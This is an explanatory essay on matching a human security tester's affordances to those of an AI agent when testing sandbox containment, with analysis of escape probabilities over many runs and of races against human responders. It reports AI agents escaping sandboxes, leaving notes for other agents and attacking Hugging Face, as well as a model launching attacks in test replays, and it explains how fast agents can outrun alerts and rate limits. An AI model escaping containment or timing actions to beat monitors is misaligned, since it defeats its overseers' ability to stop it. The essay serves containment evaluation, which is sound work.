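# Matching a human security tester's affordances to those of a contained AI system

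## The exercise, its terms and the inference drawn from it

Companies and government institutes that test AI systems usually run them inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that executes the system's commands and should keep them from affecting anything outside it. The technical limits that enforce this isolation are called containment. One way to test containment is to let the AI system attack it. Another is to have a human security researcher, the stand-in tester, start from the position the AI would have inside the sandbox and try to get out.

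Organisers may use a person in place of an AI system because the system that worries them may not exist yet or may decline to try, and because a person can explain afterwards what nearly worked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems, placed a staff member in such a role at the AI company Anthropic for three weeks in 2026. According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), the staff member was told to imagine being an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Interest in such tests has grown since the summer of 2026, when agents run by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described the attack as a warning shot.

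A human tester and an AI system can do different things, so it is unclear what anyone can learn about the AI from the tester's success or failure at getting out. The tester may have weeks for a single attempt and remembers what went wrong the day before. The AI acts faster, can run as many copies, and nominally starts every session with no memory of earlier ones.

### Sandbox, agent, harness, run

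*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes sandboxes as environments that limit a model's access to outside systems and data, so that evaluators can watch what it does without real-world harm. The sandbox is very often a container, a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on (the host). A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and is more strongly isolated from the host.

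An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model writes a command, a program outside the model called the harness executes it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes its next command. The harness also supplies the tools and manages how much of the past the model still has in view. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records each step and grades the outcome. It adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and harness together. If the harness offers no web search and no place to keep notes, the agent starts with neither, however capable the model is. This complicates using a person as a stand-in for the model, because the person brings much of a harness along, including a memory, a notebook and the habit of sleeping on a problem,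 without the organisers having decided to grant it.

A run, or episode, is one start-to-finish session of an agent on a task. Anthropic calls this a trial and recommends several per task because a model's outputs vary between trials. When a run ends, the harness discards the working context. If nothing learned in one run carries over to the next, the agent is stateless. The agent's allowance of working time within a run is its token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write. Evaluators count this text in tokens, or fragments of words.

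### In the agent's seat

Organisers have to decide where the tester starts, what counts as an escape and who is watching. The most fully specified example is a test of AI models. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 18 tasks, in each of which a model tries to escape from a container with a known type of weakness planted in it. Security experts rated the difficulty of the tasks, but no person attempted them. The set-up would still serve, almost unchanged, as a briefing for a human tester.

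The agent begins with a command line inside the container, standard utilities and a network connection, but no search tool. In most tasks it also has full administrator rights within the container. It knows that it is in a container and that its goal is to leave, but not which weakness is present. In much conventional penetration testing, by contrast, hired experts look for holes in a system and may first have to gain access to it. Marchand and colleagues assume initial access because an agent's job involves executing code inside its sandbox. A human tester standing in for the agent would be testing something different if they had to break in first.

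The benchmark defines escape as reading one particular file on the host, which is clear but leaves some decisions open. While building the tasks, Marchand and colleagues found models escaping by four unintended routes and closed them. That is right if the aim is to measure skill against a given weakness, but an exercise that tests containment should count such routes, because its purpose is to find unplanned holes. In longer runs, the models sometimes crashed their own sandbox. The team scored those runs as failures, reasoning that in a real deployment a crash would draw attention and end the agent's ability to act.

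The benchmark has no monitoring or intrusion detection, stealth brings no advantage, and talking a human operator into helping is out of scope. Its results therefore apply only to the technical barriers. If people or software also reviewed activity inside the environment, the tester would have to get out before anyone noticed in time to stop it, which is a harder task that needs to be measured separately.

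Such choices belong to the rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what testers may attack and how. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed exercises in which people attack AI models and found so little agreement on method that they drew up a list of questions for organisers. These include whether the participants' resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary" and whether the activity has a time limit. When a human tester stands in for an AI, the adversary is the AI itself, and the difficulty lies in matching the tester's resources to the AI's.

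### Affordance, skill and willingness

An affordance is something a player is able or allowed to do in the exercise, such as keep notes, run in parallel or read the documentation. Skill is how well the player uses those affordances. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) make this distinction for AI systems in general in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They define a system's available affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any set of affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. For example, a system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has browsing as an absolute capability but not a contextual one.

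They add another category, reachable capabilities, which is important for sandboxes. It includes whatever the system could do after using its current affordances to obtain more. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can open a web page with a calculator. A list of affordances drawn up at the start of an exercise may therefore be out of date an hour later, for both the person and the AI.

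Willingness is separate from both. Sharkey and colleagues speak of propensities, a system's tendencies to do some of the things it could do rather than others. The benchmark offers some evidence of how much this can matter. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first response and stopped before using up its token budget in 92 per cent of its failed runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27 per cent of runs, against 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made it a less capable agent, but given how often it quit, reluctance seems at least as likely an explanation.

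A stand-in tester has agreed to attack and is probably being paid for it, so the exercise gives evidence about whether the AI could escape but not about whether it would try. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly sorts its evidence on AI agents inside companies into means, motive and opportunity. Motive corresponds to willingness to try. Skill belongs under means, while affordances fall partly under means and partly under opportunity, which METR uses to cover whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place.

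### The AI-box experiment

An early exercise in which a human played a contained AI involved no software to break. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, was disputing a common proposal to build an AI in sealed hardware with only a text channel to its makers, so that it could do no harm until they chose to release it. He argued that an AI well beyond human intelligence would persuade them to release it. Some people replied that nothing anyone typed could change their minds, and he offered to play the AI against them.

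Two games followed, in March 2002 with Nathan Russell as the gatekeeper and in July with David McFadzean. The players talked over a private text channel. Yudkowsky would owe the gatekeeper $10 in the first game, and $20 in the second, if he was still in the box at the end. Both gatekeepers let him out. The only rules agreed beforehand were secrecy and a requirement that the gatekeeper keep listening for at least two hours. Yudkowsky (2002) recalled in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing-list message, that the second game lasted about four hours.

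He wrote a full protocol only after the second game, though he says he followed the AI's side of it in both. The AI player may offer the gatekeeper anything within the fiction but nothing outside it, which rules out real bribes. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, nor does obtaining a device in the story that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The gatekeeper must stay in the conversation but may resist by any means, including plain stubbornness, and settles disputes over the rules. The AI player, however, decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs in the game. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and the cure then works in the game.

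Neither side may reveal what was said, so nobody else can examine why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He later said that he played three more games after people began to offer stakes in the thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two.

### From the tester's result to the AI

People conclude from a stand-in exercise either that the AI would fail to escape because the tester failed, or that it could escape because the tester did. Both conclusions need a premise about how the tester and the AI compare.

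The premise can be written down. Let *p*(*A*, *s*) be the probability that a player with the set of affordances *A* and skill *s* gets out, and suppose that gaining an affordance or some skill never lowers it. If the human has every affordance of the AI and at least its skill, then

*p*(human) ≥ *p*(AI),

and whatever shows the human's chance to be small shows the AI's to be at least as small. Under that condition a human failure supports containment. If instead the AI has every affordance of the human and at least the human's skill, the inequality turns round, and a human success counts against containment. This is the dominance rule. Where each player has something that the other lacks, the rule gives no ordering, and neither conclusion holds without correction. That last case is the usual one.

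Even under dominance, a failure demonstrates much less than a success. A success shows that a way out exists, and the sandbox's owners can close it whatever they think about the AI. But a tester with a 30 per cent chance of escaping still fails seven times in ten, so a failure does not show that there is no way out. Marchand and colleagues likewise warn that the absence of successes by their models at a given token budget does not rule out a vulnerability.

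The rule's assumption that an extra affordance cannot hurt is also open to doubt, even though the player may ignore the affordance. When Marchand and colleagues told the models which weakness was present, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, while GPT-5, given a reasonable token budget, did about as well as before. They suspect that the hint made GPT-5 narrow its search too soon, which can also happen to people.

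The phrase "at least its skill" also treats skill as a single scale. Sharkey and colleagues point out that capabilities have many dimensions, and that a weaker system may have learned things a stronger one has not. For the rule to apply, the tester has to match the AI in every skill the exercise requires. The comparison also becomes outdated as models improve. In the benchmark's first round, no model solved any task in the top two difficulty levels, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. About two months after publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every one of them at least once in five tries. It had forty times the token budget, so some of the gain may not reflect greater skill, but an organiser who had judged the testers a match for the best AI in the first round would have needed to reassess them.

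The inference from the AI-box games, that a far more intelligent AI could talk its way out because a human did, is an instance of the second conclusion. The skill condition holds because the AI is assumed to be more intelligent. The affordance condition does not hold, because the human player could declare that his cancer cure worked, while a real AI would have to produce one. But a real AI might have years to talk, which the human did not.

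### Which way a mismatch misleads

An optimistic mismatch is a difference between the human tester and the AI that makes containment look stronger against the AI than it is. For example, if one tester works alone on one attempt but the AI would run as a thousand copies, the tester's failure overstates the sandbox's security. A pessimistic mismatch makes containment look weaker against the AI than it is. This would happen if the tester succeeded by phoning a friend who helped build the sandbox, but the AI had nobody to phone.

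The labels describe the difference in affordances, not the result of the exercise, so the same mismatch can undermine one conclusion and strengthen the other. If the lone tester escapes even without the copies the AI system would have, the evidence against the sandbox is stronger than if the two had been matched. Failure despite a friend's help is likewise stronger evidence that the sandbox would contain the AI system.

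Organisers can deal with a mismatch by taking the affordance away from the tester, by granting a leg-up (information or access that makes up for time or means a real adversary would have), or by leaving the difference in place and allowing for it when they interpret the result. They first need to know what the differences are. The entries below describe common arrangements, but a particular exercise may differ.

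| Affordance | Stand-in tester | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Days or weeks for one attempt | A token budget for each run |
| Speed | Human reading and typing | Many commands in the time a person needs for one |
| Copies | One person or a small team | As many parallel runs as the computing power allows |
| Memory | Recalls earlier sessions, keeps notes, plans ahead | Nominally nothing from earlier runs |
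| Knowledge | Professional experience and whatever the organisers disclose | Training data and whatever the sandbox contains |
| Tools | Own software, web search, colleagues | What the harness provides, and what the agent can build or reach |
| Rules | Rules of engagement, the law, professional caution | Instructions and training, which may or may not hold it back |

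## Working time and speed of action

A human tester and an AI agent differ in working time, action speed and deployment time. Working time is the effort that goes into one attempt, measured in hours for the person and in tokens for the agent. Action speed is how many seconds pass between commands. Deployment time is how long the real system stays in use, which may be months or years.

These differences bias the result in different directions. METR's tester at Anthropic had three weeks, far more working time than an agent gets in a short run, which is a pessimistic mismatch. But the tester typed at human speed, which is an optimistic mismatch wherever safety depends on somebody noticing an attack and stopping it. Three weeks is also much shorter than a year-long deployment, so compared with such a deployment the mismatch in working time is optimistic too. Even when the tester had more time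 than the AI, the overall direction of the bias can therefore be unclear.

### Human hours as a yardstick

To match working time, organisers need a way to relate an agent's work to a person's. One option is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is estimated. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

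The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent spends on it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So if a tester needs two hours to get out of a sandbox, GPT-5 does not necessarily have an even chance of getting out, and might succeed every time or never.

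The numbers also go out of date quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An organiser therefore can't use the measure to work out how many hours a tester would need to match the strongest models.

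The people METR timed had little context for each task, much like new hires, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long a professional would take on equivalent work in their own job.

### Tokens and hours

Organisers who want to give person and agent equal time have to convert the agent's token budget into hours. No fixed rate exists, and the rate can vary widely between models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave each model 2.5 million tokens per task on a suite of cybersecurity tasks. AISI estimates that with this budget Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks in the suite that AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours, and it solved those five on every attempt. The same number of tokens therefore corresponded to 16 minutes of expert time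 for one model and more than eight hours for the other. The eight-hour figure is uncertain because AISI has only a few human timings for those six tasks, but only a very large error could account for a thirtyfold gap.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent typically rereads its whole context before each command. If the context holds 100,000 tokens, 25 commands use 2.5 million, however little the model writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a harness made the same token budget last longer by replacing earlier steps with a summary once the context passed 130,000 tokens.

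Some benchmarks publish their limits in minutes or turns, so McFadyen and colleagues had to convert these to tokens themselves. They used the number of tokens a model had consumed in their own runs when the limit would have applied. An organiser could convert a tester's hours the same way, but the result would hold only for that model, harness and sandbox. Matching by cost gives a very different result. Marchand and colleagues report that many of their runs, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, cost about a dollar each. If a tester costs $100 an hour (an assumed figure), the money for three 40-hour weeks would pay for about 12,000 such runs.

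McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success over a wide range of token budgets rather than at one. They gave models up to a thousand times the usual published budget, on tasks from mathematics to cybersecurity, and on several benchmarks the scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, solving tasks they could not solve at small ones. A fixed budget can therefore understate the ability of each new generation by more than the last. However, scores on some benchmarks rose little with more tokens, and the paper cites earlier work in which longer runs made results worse.

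These newer results make it unsafe to assume that extra time still helps people much more than it helps models. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from 2024, the best agents outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts were ahead when both had eight hours or more. If people still had such an advantage with extra time, a tester with three weeks would be a generous stand-in for almost any agent.

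### Long runs on two security tests

An agent has to complete 32 steps to take full control of "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

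More completions followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's count for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10 runs, which AISI later changed to 3 of 10. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, a rise from three to six could be chance. The newer version also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, got about as far on "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5.

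An organiser can no longer assume that a single run accomplishes less than a day of a tester's work. At 100 million tokens, the best models sometimes do what AISI thinks would take a person half a working week. Three weeks is still longer than that, but the pessimistic mismatch is smaller than an organiser thinking of short runs would expect. AISI also expects that larger budgets would have raised the scores further.

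The tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, the container-escape benchmark of Marchand and colleagues, are much shorter. They take a professional from less than 30 minutes at the two easiest levels to an hour or two at the levels that no model solved in the first round. In that round, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at the middle level. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Marchand and colleagues caution that this holds for the scenarios taken together, but not necessarily for each weakness.

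Mythos Preview later solved the hardest levels too, but the new models' success rates on the harder scenarios levelled off even with 100 million tokens per attempt. Crashes seem to be the main reason. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, and across models the crash came at a median of 11 per cent of the way through the record of the run. Extra tokens could not help after a crash. A human tester would presumably ask somebody to restart the sandbox, and would keep whatever they had learned. If a crash would end the agent's attempt in real use, the agent lacks that affordance, and organisers should either deny the human tester a restart or record the difference as a pessimistic mismatch.

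The benchmark includes only known weaknesses, so it provides little evidence about attempts lasting several weeks, in which a tester can look for undocumented ones.

### Elapsed time and work

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model solving times. The benchmark has 70 challenges in which the player attacks an AI system to obtain a hidden string. On bear4, one of the simpler challenges, 82 per cent of 180 human users succeeded, taking an average of 41.6 hours. The models that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. The paper claims that models are more than 5,000 times faster on hard challenges.

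These hours probably include all the time between opening a challenge and solving it, including nights, day jobs and weeks when people had forgotten about it. They seem too long to be hours of work. For bear4, they would mean a full working week on a task that four in five people finished. For brig1, which 5 of 90 people and no model solved, the human average is 2,439.9 hours, or 61 weeks at 40 hours a week.

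The quickest challenge supports this reading. People averaged half an hour on it, which suggests that many finished in one sitting. Models took between 0.4 and 3.7 minutes, so they were about 8 to 75 times faster, far short of 5,000 times. METR, whose professionals were paid to work against the clock, finds that agents are typically "several times faster" on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

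The model times also need careful interpretation because they are times to a solution and exclude failed runs. Three models each solved the turtle challenge in only one of ten tries. Anyone waiting for a success would also have had to wait through the failures, and across the benchmark, failed runs used almost six times as many tokens as successful ones.

The log of an exercise with a human tester should include active hours as well as dates. Thirty hours at the keyboard spread over three weeks is a much smaller attempt than three full weeks of work. Keyboard time alone understates the effort, because people also solve problems away from the keyboard.

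### A race against the responders

Action speed makes little difference if nobody is watching. AISI's networks had no active defenders and the container benchmark had no monitoring, so an agent could take as long as its token budget allowed. Where people have to respond, speed can decide the outcome. In a hypothetical case, a route out of a sandbox has 60 steps, an alert fires at step 10, and responders need 30 minutes to shut the run down. The agent escapes if it completes the remaining 50 steps within those 30 minutes.

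A human tester who takes 6 minutes a step sets off the alert after an hour. The responders act half an hour later, when the tester has reached step 15 of 60. An agent with the same skill, taking the same route at 10 seconds a step, sets off the alert after 100 seconds and finishes in 10 minutes, more than 20 minutes before anyone acts. The containment that held against the tester would therefore have failed against the agent.

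If *n* steps remain when the alert fires, each step takes time *t*, and the response takes time *R*, the player gets out when

*n* × *t* < *R*.

With 50 steps remaining and a response time of 30 minutes, the break-even point is 36 seconds a step. The tester needs 5 hours to finish and the agent needs 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The tester's slowness makes the test misleading only when the response time is between these two figures, because the response then stops the tester but not the agent. A faster response stops both, and a slower one stops neither.

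| Illustrative player | Time from alert to escape | Position 30 minutes after the alert | Position 60 minutes after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 6 minutes a step | 5 hours | Step 15 | Step 20 |
| Agent, 72 seconds a step | 1 hour | Step 35 | Just out |
| Agent, 10 seconds a step | 8 minutes 20 seconds | Out | Out |

The agent in the middle row is five times as fast as the human, which is closer to METR's "several times", and responders who take 30 minutes catch it. So the result depends heavily on the assumed speed. Ten seconds a step is plausible, since the successful runs on turtle that Dawson and colleagues describe work out at about 3, 18 and 27 seconds a turn. But a faster agent can't shorten every step. If 5 of the 50 remaining steps involve waiting 6 minutes for a program to finish, the fast agent needs 37.5 minutes and the responders catch it.

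OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, sets two 30-minute limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, the limits allow up to an hour, which corresponds to the last column of the table if the activity surfaces at step 10. A team may act much sooner.

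The pause still depends on human judgement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an end goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. If software could end the run within 10 seconds of the alert, neither player in the example would get past step 11, and the tester's slow typing would no longer matter.

A human tester also cannot set off every alert that an agent would. OpenAI's monitors examine the model's internal activity and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and a person has neither for them to examine. This mismatch is pessimistic, because the tester may get further than an agent would before an alert fires. How much further depends on how well the monitors work, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some from Anthropic, in which a model's chain of thought did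 not always reflect its actual goals.

Organisers can correct for the tester's pace afterwards. If they record the step at which each alert fired and how many steps remained, they can substitute the agent's speed into the inequality and check whether the response would still have been in time.

### Noise and rate limits

An attacker who takes many actions in a short time tends to attract attention, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. In its technical report, OpenAI says that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's research network. Late on 4 July, sustained heavy use by agents knocked out an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. An alert followed the next day, and responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service. A slower intruder might have avoided the outage and the investigation that followed.

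Noise helps only if someone acts on it. In June the responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In July the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems by 13 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July. That response was slower than either player in the example. A person working far more slowly than the agents could also have beaten it, so matching the tester's speed more closely would have made no difference.

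OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left ample time for the 30-minute rule. The claim deserves some caution because OpenAI also says it used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, and the next attack may look different.

A rate limit, which caps how often a player may act, can remove much of the agent's advantage. In the example, a limit of one step every 36 seconds or slower would give the responders enough time to act. A human tester who takes 6 minutes a step would never reach such a limit, so the tester's failure gives no evidence that the limit works. Organisers would have to test it separately, for instance with a script that sends requests at machine speed.

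The platform that Dawson and colleagues used limits how often players may send requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran into the limit in 38 per cent of its attempts and averaged almost 20 refused requests per run. It still solved challenges in 34 per cent of runs, the third-best rate of the 12 models. The limit delayed the models, but nobody was using the delay to stop them. A rate limit also covers only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent can still work at full speed inside its sandbox. A limit on each agent does little to slow many agents running in parallel.

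### Weeks of testing, months of use

Over months of deployment, software changes, researchers publish new flaws, and developers replace one model with another. Giving a tester more working time does not reproduce these changes, because an exercise lasting weeks tests the system as it stood in that period, against the attacks that were possible then.

OpenAI's published timeline shows how much a short exercise could miss. On 12 May 2026, an agent left the first note for other agents on the internal package service. On 26 May, an agent used that service to reach the internet. Agents gained administrator access to the service on 26 June and began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A three-week exercise that began with the first note would have ended on 2 June, catching the unintended internet access but missing the administrator access and the attack on Hugging Face. The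 timeline covers many agents in many runs rather than one long attempt, so it is weak evidence of how long a single determined attacker would need.

Part of the testing time also has to start again after a repair. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, and it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to the internet through the same service. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux operating system to gain further access to the company's own infrastructure. Even an excellent tester would probably have missed that flaw in an exercise held before it was published.

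If each week brings an independent 5 per cent chance that a new, usable weakness opens up, the chance of at least one is 14 per cent over a three-week exercise and 74 per cent over six months. The real rate for any given sandbox is unknown, and owners who patch quickly will shorten the life of each weakness. But even a thorough tester cannot find weaknesses that appear after a three-week exercise ends. Organisers can repeat the exercise after major changes, or use leg-ups to replace some of what a longer exercise might have found.

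## Parallel copies and repeated attempts

When a human tester stands in for an AI system, one person usually gets one attempt, while a company may run AI agents in the same kind of sandbox thousands of times. Containment fails if an agent escapes even once, so a chance of escape that is negligible in one run can become large over thousands. One tester's failure to escape is almost no evidence about that larger risk, so the mismatch makes the sandbox look safer than it is.

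The chances add up the same way whether the runs happen in parallel or one after another. But running them in parallel matters because more runs may still be going when somebody notices that something is wrong.

### How small chances add up

Let *p* be the chance that one run ends in an escape. The run then stays inside with chance 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all *N* of them stay inside is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one gets out is therefore

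1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of escape, the chance of at least one escape in *N* = 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A human tester who made one attempt would have a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping, so the organisers would almost certainly see the sandbox hold.

| Chance per run | 1 run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
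| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.00005 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The same problem arises with chatbots. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluators typically try hundreds or thousands of queries on a model that will process billions a day. Because some queries are far more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability *p*ᵢ of doing so. The risk of at least one harmful answer is then 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ᵢ), and much of that risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

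For a sandbox, the counterpart would be a few tasks or configurations where escape is unusually easy. An exercise held in a typical configuration will probably miss them. If organisers can run only one exercise, they should probably hold it in the configuration they trust least.

### What a series of failures can prove

Suppose that testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is small if *p* is large. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

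*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 15 failed attempts, the limit is 18 per cent. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, which gives 20 per cent here and becomes more accurate as *n* grows. A single failed attempt rules out very little, because the limit is then 95 per cent.

The limit is an upper bound on *p*, not an estimate of it. Fifteen failures are too few to distinguish a perfect sandbox from one that lets out nearly one attempt in five. At that rate, another 15 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one escape.

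An organiser can also start from the risk they are willing to accept. To keep the chance of any escape over 1,000 independent runs to 5 per cent, *p* must be no more than 1 − 0.95^(1/1000), or about 0.00005. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is that low takes about 58,000 attempts without an escape. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of planned runs, at about 58 attempts per run. Even an organiser willing to accept a 50 per cent chance of an escape over 1,000 runs would need about 4,300 such attempts.

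No human exercise can supply such numbers. If each attempt took one working day, 58,000 attempts would take a tester more than 230 years. One person's attempts are also not independent, because the tester remembers earlier ones and will tend to overlook the same things each time. A human exercise can find escape routes for the owners to close, but it can't establish that the rate of escape is low.

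Confidence in a sandbox comes partly from its design and partly from failed attempts to escape it. A sandbox with no network connection, for example, has fewer ways to fail than one with a filtered connection. That is a good reason to believe the rate is well below 18 per cent, but most of the support for the low figure then comes from analysing the design. The exercise adds a check that the designers have not overlooked something a skilled person would find.

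### Letting the model make the attempts

An AI system can make 58,000 attempts. Many runs in the container-escape benchmark described earlier cost about a dollar each, so 58,000 short runs would cost about $58,000, though longer ones would cost far more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards to have the model attack the sandbox before an evaluation begins. The model should stop and report if it gets out, and people should supervise it closely. Anthropic recommends doing this at length because an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs. If the model never got out, that would be evidence only about that model in that sandbox, and only if the model really tried.

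Jones and colleagues offer a way to test with fewer attempts. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even when no harmful answer has appeared yet. They then fit a curve to the ten highest estimates and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

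Doing the same for sandbox escapes would be hard. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a particular short answer directly from the model, whereas an escape takes many steps, each of which depends on what the sandbox returns. A tenfold difference in *p* also matters a great deal. If *p* is 0.0005 instead of 0.00005, the chance of at least one escape over 1,000 runs is 39 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

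*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for efficiently producing realistic examples of rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tests beats a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour occurs and then trains a copy on the examples collected. Collecting those first examples can still take many runs. If the behaviour occurs with probability *p* = 0.001 per run, each example would take about 1,000 runs on average.

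### Copies with the same blind spots

Copies of one model are not independent, because they share the same training. If one copy overlooks a weakness, the next will probably overlook it too. On the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, a few more copies would probably have failed too.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the sandbox has a flaw the model can find. If the flaw exists, each run has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, and if it doesn't, no run can escape. The chance for a single run is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as before. But over 1,000 runs the chance of at least one escape is 10 per cent rather than 63, and a million more copies would not raise it.

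The chance that at least one of *N* copies succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, rises more and more slowly as *p* increases, so any uncertainty about *p* that all the copies share can only lower that chance. The independent formula therefore overstates what extra copies add, unless they pass discoveries to one another.

The average number of escapes does not fall, however. With independent runs, an owner can expect one escape per 1,000 runs. In the example with the shared flaw, nine owners in ten see none and the tenth sees about ten. Shared blind spots make a breach less likely, but if one occurs, others are more likely too.

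They also make test runs of the same model more informative. In the example, 300 runs without an escape would lower the chance that the flaw exists from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. That figure assumes a 1 per cent chance of escape per run if the flaw exists, but nobody would know the real chance in practice. Organisers learn less about such a flaw from a human tester's failures, since the person may not see what the model sees.

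Organisers can make copies differ by varying the prompts, the harness or the sampling (the randomness in how a model picks each next word). Using different models should help more. When Anthropic replayed one incident from a fixed point, its Mythos 5 model launched an attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

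### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of people with a system that works in parallel. The comparison took place on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers recruited ten security professionals, paid each a flat $2,000, and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The participants started with a student's level of access.

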